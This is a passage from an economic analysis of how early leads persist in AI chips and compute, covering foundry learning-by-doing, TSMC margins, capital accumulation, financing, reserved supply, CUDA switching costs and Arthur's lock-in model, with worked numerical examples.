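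|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | −0.066 | | | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other technologies | −0.191 | 0.174 | | 12.4% |
| Also other suppliers' output of the same technology | −0.364 | 0.179 | 0.138 | 22.3% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last version, in which the 95 percent confidence interval for the learning rate runs from 16.4 to 27.9 percent. The estimate of μ is 0.138, so a supplier learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from one made abroad. The standard error of μ is 0.058, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 40.

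The learning rate changes so much between versions because of latecomers' prices. For chips with 90-nanometre features, prices in Taiwan and Japan started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a lower price, which then fell slowly. If suppliers learn only from their own output, China seems to have learned very little. If they also learn from others, China's price started low because Taiwan and Japan had already solved the problems.

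The 22 percent estimate depends on that second reading. A temporary subsidy for new production could also explain a low starting price. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they found the same pattern in other countries that entered late, and adjusted for wages and lasting cost differences between countries. Their explanation is reasonable, though direct cost data would be more convincing. The spillover also includes improvements in equipment from firms such as ASML, which sell to several foundries. These improvements lower a latecomer's costs, but benefiting from them is not quite the same as learning from a rival's production.

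Another weakness is that the survey identifies foundries only by country, so Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single supplier. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but it counts anything one Taiwanese foundry learns from another as the supplier's own experience. The sevenfold ratio therefore compares production at home with production abroad. It cannot test Irwin and Klenow's finding that national borders make no difference to spillovers, and it may not apply to two rivals in the same country. The data also end before foundries began making today's AI accelerators.

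### What a fourfold lead is worth

Suppose a leader has made 4 million units and a follower 1 million, and both have the same starting cost and a learning rate of 20 percent. The leader is two doublings ahead, so if neither learns from the other, its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the follower's, or 36 percent lower.

If a firm learns one third as much from a rival's unit as from its own, the leader's experience is 4 + 1/3 = 4.33 million and the follower's is 1 + 4/3 = 2.33 million. The leader now has only 1.86 times as much experience, and its cost is 18 percent lower than the follower's. The follower gains much more from the spillovers because its rival is much larger.

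| Assumptions | Leader's experience (millions) | Follower's experience (millions) | Leader's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% learning, no spillovers | 4 | 1 | 36% |
| 20% learning, one-third spillovers | 4.33 | 2.33 | 18% |
| Same, with 5 million more units from other firms | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| Goldberg and colleagues' g and μ, one technology | 4.14 | 1.55 | 30% |

Spillovers also limit the leader's cost advantage. With one-third spillovers, the leader can never have more than three times the follower's experience, so its cost advantage cannot exceed 30 percent, even if it has made a thousand times as many units. With Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, the limit is about 51 percent. Without spillovers, the advantage could approach 100 percent.

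A leader also has to keep outselling its rival to maintain this cost advantage. If both firms in the first row make another 4 million units, their totals rise to 8 million and 5 million, and the advantage shrinks from 36 to 14 percent.

As with fixed costs, whether such a gap keeps rivals out depends on the price. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so it spent about $32 to make each $100 of goods. A foundry at the 36 percent disadvantage would spend about $50, so it could match TSMC's price and still earn a gross margin of about 50 percent. This estimate is rough because TSMC's margin averages old and new processes, but it suggests that a gap in experience would not exclude a rival at today's prices if the rival could make a comparable product and fill its plant.

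These gaps are much larger between foundries than between chip designers, because rival designers share TSMC's production experience. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said during the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC makes all the different kinds of AI processor with similar leading-edge processes. Nvidia may therefore have four times a competitor's output at the same foundry without having anything like a 36 percent advantage in the cost of its silicon. Some learning is specific to a design, because each design needs its own set of masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, and Nvidia can keep that learning to itself.

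### What happens when a new generation arrives

A foundry replaces its most advanced process every few years. If none of the experience from the old process carries over, the leader and the follower both start the new one with no experience. If all of it does, the leader begins the new generation as far ahead as it finished the last one.

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips usually did little to help firms produce the next. It made a substantial difference in only two of the seven cases they tested, the moves from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. Consistent with this, seven new firms began making DRAM when the 64-kilobit generation arrived, while five others left. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so a lead based on experience did not last long.

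Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Gruber suggests that this could explain why Intel stayed in the lead through several generations. The two studies disagree about whether learning carries over between generations, the point that matters most for a lasting lead. Both found significant spillovers between firms, and in both it made little difference whether a rival was domestic or foreign.

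Gruber's explanation for Intel is not the only possible one. *Product Innovation and Persistence of Leadership* (1990) describes a regular pattern in market shares over successive generations and explains it with a model in which firms choose when to enter. Some firms may lead repeatedly because they enter early each time. The model also includes learning, but a steady ranking of firms does not by itself measure how much knowledge carries over between generations.

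Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, report a result between these two extremes. Firms with experience of the previous generation were more likely to adopt a new process, but experience with older technologies made no detectable difference. The result concerns adoption rather than cost, though it suggests that a firm that misses one generation may have trouble joining the next.

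The foundry estimates imply a more durable lead. In Goldberg and colleagues' equation, a wafer made with another technology counts for 0.179 of a wafer made with the current one. A leader that had made 400,000 wafers would begin a new technology with the equivalent of about 72,000 wafers of experience, and a follower that had made 100,000 would begin with about 18,000. The leader would still have four times as much experience, and its cost would be about 40 percent lower from the start. That cost advantage is probably overestimated, because the equation leaves out knowledge going out of date and followers learning from the leader's older technologies. Still, even a small carry-over can preserve a large lead if the leader has made far more wafers in the past.

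### Why some knowledge is lost

Engineers usually develop a process in one plant and then move it to another for mass production. Hatch and Mowery found that some of what the engineers learn applies only to the original plant, so the firm loses it in the move. Firms did better when they had a dedicated development plant, placed it close to the production plant and used the same equipment in both. Introducing a new process also slowed learning on existing ones because it took engineers away from them. A leader with many processes in production has more to lose from that disruption.

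TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it starts its newest process in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research and development. It began making 2-nanometre chips there in late 2025, while its plants in Arizona and Japan are due to start making the older 3-nanometre generation in 2027 and 2028. Knowledge may pass between rival firms as easily across borders as within them, but a firm can still find it hard to move its own newest process overseas. Taiwan therefore gets the first experience with each new TSMC generation as long as the company's research stays there.

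Low early yields can make chips more expensive to produce. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAM, assuming that a wafer cost $1,000. A chip would have cost about $15 if every chip on the wafer had worked. Low early yields added almost $14 to one early entrant's cost per chip, compared with the process with the best yields. The gaps narrowed but were still there after three years. Across a wider group of products, factories that began with many defects had trouble catching up, especially on the most advanced processes.

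Memory makers lost even more money by arriving late than by starting badly, because prices fell quickly after a new chip appeared. A new generation thus gives a follower its best opportunity to catch up, but only if its process is ready early and works reasonably well. TSMC says that developing a new process, building the plants and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. In July 2026 it reported a yield of nearly 90 percent on a test memory chip for its A14 process, which is not due for volume production until 2028. Test memory is easier to make than a large AI processor, but the result shows that a foundry does much of its learning before it sells the first chip from a new process. A rival with enough money and skilled engineers can do some of that work without first winning a large share of the market.

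### What TSMC's margins reveal

A new generation of chips initially lowers margins even for TSMC, the industry leader. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in volume in late 2022 and, as of April 2026, expected their gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026. It forecast that the newer 2-nanometre process would reduce its overall margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* reports that the overall margin for that quarter was 66.4 percent and that 2-nanometre chips made up 8 percent of sales.

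If the new process made up 8 percent of sales and lowered TSMC's overall margin by 3 to 4 points, its own margin was about 38 to 50 points below that of TSMC's other products. Those products had a margin of about 70 percent, so the new process had a margin of roughly 20 to 32 percent.

Learning explains only part of the difference. Depreciation on new machines is highest in their early years, and a plant that is not yet full spreads it over fewer wafers. TSMC says that margins on its older processes are generally very high once it has fully depreciated the equipment. A rise in margin over four years therefore cannot be converted into a learning rate. The rise does show that TSMC's cost advantage is probably smallest when a process is new. Its older processes earn enough profit to sustain it through that period.

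Processes are also lasting longer than the memory generations that Irwin and Klenow studied. TSMC is still building new plants for its 3-nanometre process, including one that will open about six years after the process entered production. It is also converting 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre chips, so some of its equipment, as well as its knowledge, carries over between generations. TSMC expects the 2-nanometre process to last longer than the 3-nanometre one, and A14 to last longer still. If TSMC is right, leaders will have more time to gain experience before each new generation, and followers will have fewer chances to start on equal terms.

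### Learning to run a cluster

Companies that run large clusters may also improve with practice. A training run usually needs all its chips to work together, so one failure can stop the whole job until engineers isolate the fault and restart from the last saved copy. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that each fail once every five years on average, one fails about every 26 minutes. If the cluster loses 10 minutes to each failure, it is productive 72 percent of the time. An operator that learns to recover in 3 minutes raises this to 90 percent and cuts the cost of each productive hour by 19 percent. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the same improvement cuts that cost by less than 3 percent.

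These numbers are invented. Irwin and Klenow's 20 percent and Goldberg and colleagues' 22 percent are learning rates for making chips, so neither should be used to estimate how fast data centre operators improve. To estimate a rate for clusters, researchers would need several years of records on failures and utilisation (the share of a cluster's capacity that does useful work) from several operators using the same type of chip. If the chips differed, researchers could mistake the effect of a more reliable new accelerator for the effect of operator experience.

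An operator's potential gains are also limited. Once a cluster is productive 90 percent of the time, eliminating the remaining interruptions would cut the cost of a productive hour by only another 10 percent. The cluster's owner might not keep the benefit to itself, either. A developer such as OpenAI, which rents most of its capacity, can improve its own software for handling failures and take it to another cloud company. Nvidia can use what it learns from one customer's faults to help all its other customers.

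## Installed capital and reserved inputs

A company that has run large clusters for years also owns the chips it bought for them, while a newcomer starts with none. The value of that head start depends on how quickly old chips lose their usefulness and how many new ones companies are buying. At recent growth rates, most of that value disappears within two years if the newcomer can match the leader's purchases. Matching them is hard because other companies may already have reserved the memory, electricity and customers that a new cluster needs.

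### How the stock of compute changes

Economists track equipment with an accumulation equation, in which next year's stock equals this year's stock, less depreciation, plus investment. *GATE* adds progress in chip design. In yearly steps, its equation for compute is roughly:

K₁ = (1 − δ) × K₀ + h × I

Here K₀ is this year's stock of computing power, K₁ is next year's, δ is the share lost to depreciation, I is the money spent on new chips, and h is the computing power that a dollar buys. Better software makes every chip in the stock more productive, but better hardware raises only h, so a company that bought its chips two years ago gets nothing from newer designs until it buys again.

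Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled roughly every five years. These rates imply that arithmetic per dollar doubles about every two years. The cost of a given amount of arithmetic therefore falls by about 29 percent a year, close to the 30 percent that GATE uses for δ.

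GATE's 30 percent depreciation rate covers both hardware failures and obsolescence. A new Nvidia chip lowers the value of an old one but doesn't slow it down, so the rate is reasonable for a cluster's value but probably too high for its computing power. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, has doubled only about every 3.3 years, and bandwidth per dollar has taken roughly a decade to double. Old chips should therefore keep more of their value in work that depends on memory bandwidth, which includes much of inference.

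Installed compute is growing much faster than it wears out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 its *AI chips* put the latest yearly growth at a factor of 2.6. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023.

### How quickly a newcomer can catch up

Suppose a leader owns 100,000 accelerators and buys 200,000 more in a year, tripling its stock to 300,000. A newcomer that starts with nothing and buys the same number ends the year with two thirds of the leader's stock. If the leader triples its stock again, it buys 600,000 more and reaches 900,000. If the newcomer matches that purchase, it reaches 800,000, or eight ninths of the leader's stock.

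If the leader's stock grows by a factor of G each year, the newcomer's share of it after n years is:

1 − ((1 − δ)/G)ⁿ

The example ignores retirement, so δ is 0. Retirement helps the newcomer, because the leader has more old chips to replace.

| Leader's yearly growth | After one year, no retirement | After two years, no retirement | After two years, 30% retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 67% | 89% | 95% |
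| Doubles | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Grows by 20% | 17% | 31% | 66% |

When the supply of compute grows fast, older chips do little to lock in the leader's advantage. If growth slowed to 20 percent a year and chips lasted, the same head start would protect the leader for much longer.

OpenAI's growth in 2025 gives a rough idea of what it would cost to match a leader. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. A rival that started 2025 with nothing and matched those additions would have finished the year with 78 percent of OpenAI's capacity. Amazon built a data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, that cost about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At that price, matching OpenAI's additions would have cost about $68 billion.

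OpenAI rents its compute, so it did not have to find $68 billion. Its 2025 compute budget was about $17 billion, roughly a third of the $50 billion it has committed for 2026. A new AI developer therefore needs much less money to catch up than a new cluster owner does, if a cloud company is willing to build for it.

A well-funded newcomer can build a single record-breaking site much more easily than it can match a rival's purchases over several years. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 1 site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) became the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have since held the record, which has doubled every seven months. But at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's total capacity was only 35 percent of OpenAI's.

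The five big American hyperscalers raised their share of the world's AI computing power from 63 to 71 percent between early 2024 and the end of 2025 by continuing to buy. If the world's stock followed Epoch AI's trend of growing 3.3-fold a year, it grew about eightfold in that time, and the five companies must have bought about 72 percent of the new capacity. Only about a ninth of what they held at the end would then have been in place at the start, so their lead depends on what lets them keep buying.

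### Profits and cheap finance

The table shows the largest buyers' spending plans for 2026, using figures from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investment site's summary of company forecasts.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $140 billion |
| Oracle (year to May 2027) | $92.5 billion |
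| SpaceX | $85.6 billion |
| CoreWeave | $38 billion |
| Nebius | $27 billion |

These figures cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. But NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of its budget would go to AI. The first four companies account for three quarters of the total. They made their profits in search, advertising, software and online retail, so some of their advantage in AI comes from success in older markets.

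Even those profits are no longer enough to fund capital spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five hyperscalers was growing about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing about 23 percent. On those trends, their combined spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Meta was projected to reach that point about a year later, but its spending exceeded its cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months.

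The five companies are raising the difference from investors. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that they issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. A newcomer with no other business would struggle to borrow that much.

Access to money matters more than the interest rate, but a low rate is a bigger advantage in owning sites than in owning chips. Suppose one company borrows at 5 percent and another borrows the same amount at 10 percent, and each repays in equal yearly instalments. The second company pays 12 percent more a year for chips that it must pay off in four years, and 46 percent more for a building or power plant that it can pay off over 20 years.

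### Reserved chips, memory and packaging

Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. Long-term memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. The total is about six times Nvidia's $65.3 billion profit for that quarter. Nvidia has also said it could pay suppliers in advance or help them finance expansion.

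Reservations can leave a rival waiting for parts, which owning old chips does not do. This is now true of memory as well as packaging. Samsung expects the AI memory shortage to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), so existing contracts are likely to matter more for a while.

These contracts are fairly short, however. Nvidia expects $69 billion of the purchases by January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following year. Only 30 percent of the total comes later. To keep its priority with suppliers, Nvidia has to keep making new commitments, and it must pay for what it has already committed to buy even if its sales fall.

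Reservations also help create new capacity, some of which rivals may eventually use. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes Nvidia's agreement of nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. It also describes a plan to raise Nvidia's share of capacity at Kinsus, which makes the base layers for chip packages, to more than 3.5 times its present level. The Kinsus capacity is set aside for Nvidia, so rivals gain from it only if Nvidia later buys less.

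Google's recent growth is good evidence that Nvidia has not closed off the supply chain. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the total computing power shipped doubled, by Epoch AI's count. But Google and Broadcom are large, established customers, and a small designer placing its first order may find it much harder to secure supply.

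### Sites and electricity

Chips cannot be used until a data centre can power them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that going from project approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the United States, 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (before allowing for the effects of the war in Iran), and two to three years in most of the other countries studied.

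They also built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre. Opening an American one a year late costs its owner $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. At full capacity the site would bring in nearly $200 million a month, but a delay mostly postpones this revenue, so the owner loses much less than a year's sales. The exact figures depend on many assumptions, but a year's delay plausibly costs more than doubled electricity prices as long as computing power rents for many times what the electricity costs.

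A delay also has a large effect on a company's position. If two companies have equal stocks and one cannot connect any new chips for a year while the other triples its stock, the delayed company falls to a third of its rival's capacity. If the rival triples again the following year and the delayed company matches its purchases, the delayed company recovers to seven ninths. When growth is this fast, a company can quickly lose its position and regain it, as long as it has somewhere to put the chips.

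Sites last longer than the equipment inside them. The model assumes that a site lasts twelve years, enough for three generations of chips that last four years each. When the owner replaces the first generation, it already has the building, the cooling and the grid connection, while a newcomer might wait two years for them. The owner keeps an advantage even though much of the cooling and power-line infrastructure may need upgrading, because newer racks draw more power.

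The same reasoning applies to countries. The United States hosts most of the world's large AI clusters partly because developers can build there quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth in their ranking of ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Existing sites would remain, but at current growth rates they would soon make up a minority of the world's capacity.

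### Long contracts with customers

Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of orders on its books in October 2026, more than three years of revenue at its current rate of $46 billion a quarter. Contracts like these make it easier to borrow, because lenders can see where the repayments will come from. They also keep customers from leaving, because a developer that has agreed to pay for capacity until 2029 gains little from a cheaper offer in 2027 unless it needs more capacity.

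Most developers need more compute. If a developer's needs triple in a year, its existing contracts cover only a third of what it will use, and other suppliers can compete for the rest. Anthropic, for example, made a deal with SpaceXAI when it already rented most of its capacity from Amazon and Google. Long contracts therefore protect a cloud company's revenue better than they protect its market share.

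Some commitments last much longer than a chip's useful life. Nvidia has provided $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, during which the site will need several sets of chips. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would be liable for some of the cost and would probably lose chip sales as well.

### From compute to revenue and back to investment

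These advantages can reinforce one another. A company with more compute can serve more users or train a better model, which brings in revenue. It can use that revenue to buy more compute or to borrow the money for it. If each cycle leaves the leader with more to invest than its rivals, an early lead can grow even after the original chips are obsolete.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and power equipment. Cloud companies listed similar racks at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running one cost about $0.2 million a year. At those prices, a fully used rack pays for itself within about a year.

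Suppose an owner reinvests everything it earns and loses 30 percent of its stock each year. Its capacity then changes each year by a factor of:

1 − 0.3 + (rent − running cost) / cost of a rack

At a rent of $6.6 million, the factor is 0.7 + 6.4/4.5, or about 2.1, so the owner can double its capacity every year without borrowing. If the rent falls by half, the factor is 1.4. If the rent falls by three quarters, the factor is 1.02, and the owner can do little more than replace the racks it retires. Idle racks have the same effect as lower rents, so a cloud company with half its racks idle and rents at half their old level would also stop growing.

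Real companies are further from funding their own growth than this calculation suggests. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $77.3 billion on capital and earned $46 billion in cloud revenue. Amazon pays for buildings and chips before they earn anything, and large customers usually negotiate prices below list price. Some of the compute also goes to research or Amazon's own products and brings in no rent.

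Debt is therefore the most visible weak point. Oracle's capital spending reached 174 percent of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*, and its credit rating is one notch above junk. Shareholders are getting impatient too. Alphabet lost 12.3 percent of its market value in a day in October 2026, after reporting that its cloud revenue had doubled. If lenders and shareholders stopped funding expansion, companies could expand only as fast as their own cash flow allowed. Microsoft could then keep buying for longer than Oracle or CoreWeave.

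There is less sign of overcapacity. Carpinelli and colleagues found data centres running at close to full capacity, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Some of that demand comes from companies that Nvidia supports. Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Not all of those companies buy Nvidia's chips, but a fall in AI revenue could reduce its sales and the value of its investments at the same time.

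### Whether existing capacity keeps rivals out

A company might build capacity partly to discourage others from entering the market. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm could do this by holding more capacity than it needed and threatening to use it if a rival entered. Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the threat works only if the firm would still want to carry it out after the rival had entered. Irreversible investment makes the threat believable because the firm cannot recover what it spent on the capacity, and using it adds very little further cost.

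An owner that has already paid for a rack will keep renting it out for anything above the running cost of $0.2 million a year. A newcomer must also recover the $4.5 million it pays for the rack. If rents fall 29 percent a year as better chips arrive, and a rack lasts four years, the newcomer needs a first-year rent of about $2.1 million to break even before interest. Established owners with enough racks could push that rent down to $1.5 million and still cover their running costs. Entry would then be unprofitable, and a newcomer that expected this would stay out.

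Listed rents at the start of 2026 were more than three times the newcomer's break-even level, so existing capacity was far too small to deter entry. Keeping rents down to that level would also be difficult. If demand triples every year, racks that could serve the entire market today could serve only a third of it next year and a ninth the year after, or 23 and 5 percent if 30 percent of the racks are retired each year. The newcomer could wait a year or two and then enter with chips that provide up to twice as much arithmetic per dollar.

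An established owner could respond by building ahead of demand every year. Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey showed in 1980 that a firm using equipment to deter entry must replace it before it wears out, or a rival could enter as the old equipment fails. This costs more when the equipment has a shorter life. For accelerators, it would mean spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to keep prices low, and those low prices would reduce the revenue available for the next round of building.

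The argument fits foundries better. A leading-edge plant has few other uses and can keep producing for many years, especially now that TSMC's processes are lasting longer. A company deciding whether to build a competing plant has to consider that TSMC could cut prices and still cover the running costs of its existing plants. TSMC's high margins suggest that it isn't doing this now.

### When old chips compete with new ones

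Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable product competes with its own past and future sales. Customers who already have the product do not need another, and customers who expect a lower price later may wait.

Suppose a chip is worth $50,000 to some buyers over its lifetime, including $15,000 in the first year, and only $20,000 to others. The seller would like to charge the first group $50,000, but once they have bought, it can make more money by cutting the price to $20,000 for everyone else. If the first group expects that cut, they can wait a year, losing $15,000 of use but saving $30,000 on the price. They will therefore pay at most $35,000 now. The seller loses part of its pricing power even though it has no competitors.

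*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies Coase's argument to the AI supply chain. Coase argued that buyers of a durable good will hold off if they expect the seller to cut its price. For now, rapid growth mostly protects Nvidia from this problem. When the world's stock of computing power triples in a year, buyers add two new units for every old one, and a buyer who waits loses customers to one who didn't. Nvidia was also planning price increases for its 2028 financial year to offset higher supply costs.

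Slower growth would make old chips much stronger competitors. If the stock grew by 20 percent a year and owners retired 30 percent of it, old chips would still provide about 58 percent of the next year's computing power. Owners could move them to less demanding work, as Carpinelli and colleagues expect, and rent them out cheaply. Competition from old chips would probably be strongest in inference, because memory bandwidth per dollar has improved slowly, and weaker in frontier training, where developers want the fastest chips available.

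A company can avoid some of this problem by renting out its chips instead of selling them. Google owns most of its TPUs, so if a new generation makes the old one less valuable, Google bears the loss and has a reason to consider it when setting prices. Nvidia's customers bear most of the loss on the chips they buy, but Nvidia has started to share more of it through $32 billion of agreements with smaller AI cloud companies. Nvidia sells them hardware and also receives part of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum, so it would lose some of its own income on those chips if it cut the price of the next generation too far.

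## Software, switching costs and custom chips

Accelerators lose most of their value within a few years, but the software that engineers write for them can last much longer. A laboratory that replaces old Nvidia chips with new ones keeps most of its code. If it moves to chips from Google or AMD, it has to rewrite and test part of that code before it can train models on them. A buyer's switching cost is what it must spend or lose to change suppliers. A high switching cost can keep buyers with a supplier whose chips are no longer the best value, so early sales could protect a leader long after the original chips are obsolete.

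### What ties users to a chip

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is a set of programming tools for using GPUs on work other than graphics. It is free but supports only Nvidia's chips. Most AI engineers rarely write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks a model into standard operations and passes each one to a kernel, a short program that carries it out on a particular chip. PyTorch also works with AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so a fairly standard model may need few changes to its PyTorch code to run on them.

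The kernels are harder to move. Engineers tune them to the memory and arithmetic units of one kind of chip, and a kernel that is fast on an Nvidia GPU may be slow on another chip or not run at all. Litowitz and colleagues report that AI clusters reach only 45 to 55 percent of their theoretical speed, so tuning makes a large difference. A rival chip might cost 20 percent less for the same theoretical speed. But if a laboratory's code reaches 50 percent of that speed on Nvidia's chips and only 40 percent on the rival's, switching saves nothing, because price and useful work both fall by a fifth.

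Large training runs also depend on networking. Nvidia sells the links that join its chips and supplies the software that moves data among them. A laboratory that switches chips may have to change how it divides a model across the cluster and how it recovers from failures. Its engineers, who may have used CUDA for years, also lose time learning other tools.

Code that a laboratory has tuned for Nvidia's chips gives only that laboratory a reason to stay with Nvidia. The benefits that CUDA users create for each other give both existing and new laboratories a reason to choose Nvidia. Users publish code for CUDA, find its bugs and learn skills that employers want, so each new user makes it a little more useful to the next. These shared benefits matter most for path dependence because they can turn a small early lead into a larger one.

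### Why cloud customers rarely move

Companies that rent computing power face other costs when they switch providers. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that less than 1 percent of cloud customers switch each year. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10 percent.

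One barrier to switching clouds is egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their data centres. Cloud services also differ in their features and interfaces, so a customer that switches may have to rebuild its applications, and its staff may not know the new cloud. The CMA concluded that such barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. It was less worried about contracts in which customers promise to spend a minimum amount, because it found that rivals could compete against them profitably.

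A low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied, but many customers told the CMA that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits. The CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital.

These findings apply only loosely to training compute. The CMA noted that a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rent accelerators, and that AI had not yet much changed competition in the wider cloud market. Egress fees matter less to a large AI developer than to a company with a smaller cloud budget. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, moving 10 petabytes of data costs $500,000. That is a quarter of the annual cloud bill for a retailer spending $2 million a year, but a negligible share of an AI developer's compute budget of several billion dollars.

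Egress fees are also becoming less important. The European Union's Data Act limits what cloud companies may charge customers for switching, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft have since agreed to remove the fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch. The CMA said it was not yet clear whether this would give customers more choice. Customers would still need to rebuild their applications, which would probably cost many of them more than the fees.

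### How a small lead can decide the winner

Switching costs explain why customers stay, but not how one supplier came to have most of them. The best-known model of that process is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which showed that when each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance can determine which one wins. The steps below follow an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

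Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an older one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. The value of a technology to a buyer is:

value = starting value + r × number of earlier adopters

Suppose r is $1,000, because every additional user brings better software and more trained engineers. Each buyer leans towards A or B and initially values it at $4,500 more than the other.

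At first everyone buys their favourite, so each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A gets five adopters ahead, its extra users are worth $5,000 to any buyer, which outweighs the $4,500 preference for B. The next buyer therefore chooses A even if it prefers B, and so does every later buyer, because A's lead keeps growing. Likewise, if B gets five ahead, every later buyer chooses B. One of them is practically certain to reach a lead of five, which takes 25 purchases on average.

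The chance that A wins is:

(lead that B needs + A's head start) / (lead that A needs + lead that B needs)

From an even start, this is 5/10, or 50 percent. If A has a head start of three, it is 8/10, or 80 percent.

The better technology can lose. Suppose buyers who lean towards B prefer it by $9,500 instead of $4,500, so A needs a lead of ten to win them over. If everyone used B instead of A, half the buyers would lose $4,500 and half would gain $9,500, an average gain of $2,500. Yet A would still win one time in three (5/15) from an even start and slightly more than half the time (8/15) with a head start of three.

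Small subsidies do not help a technology once its rival has won. When A is 100 adopters ahead, a buyer who prefers B by $4,500 would still give up $95,500 by choosing it. If each adoption instead made a technology less attractive, for example by using up scarce inputs, buyers would turn to whichever technology was behind, and the two would end up with about equal shares whatever the early order. Arthur also found that both can survive if the benefits of adoption eventually level off. They may well level off for chip software, since the ten-thousandth CUDA programmer probably adds less than the hundredth.

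Arthur's model assumes many small buyers who do not coordinate. Each buys once, cannot wait, never switches and considers only past adoptions. Nobody owns the competing technologies, so no seller can cut its price to attract early customers. The accelerator market differs on almost every point. Nvidia owns CUDA, and a few companies buy most of the chips, come back every year and can use two kinds of chip at once. The model better describes the many small companies and university groups that choose whatever most others use. Expectations could strengthen their lock-in, because a buyer who thinks CUDA will remain the standard may choose it even when its present advantage is small.

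### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, Arthur's strongest critics, argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that "path dependence" covered three different claims, which they ranked by degree. The table's AI chip examples are hypothetical.

| Degree | Meaning | Example from AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but the outcome is as good as any other | Nvidia leads because it started early, and another leader would have served buyers equally well |
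| Second | The outcome looks worse in hindsight, but nobody could have known at the time | Researchers chose GPUs before anyone could tell that another design would suit AI better |
| Third | A better outcome was feasible, and people knew enough to choose it, but did not | Buyers know that moving together would save more than it cost, but they all stay |

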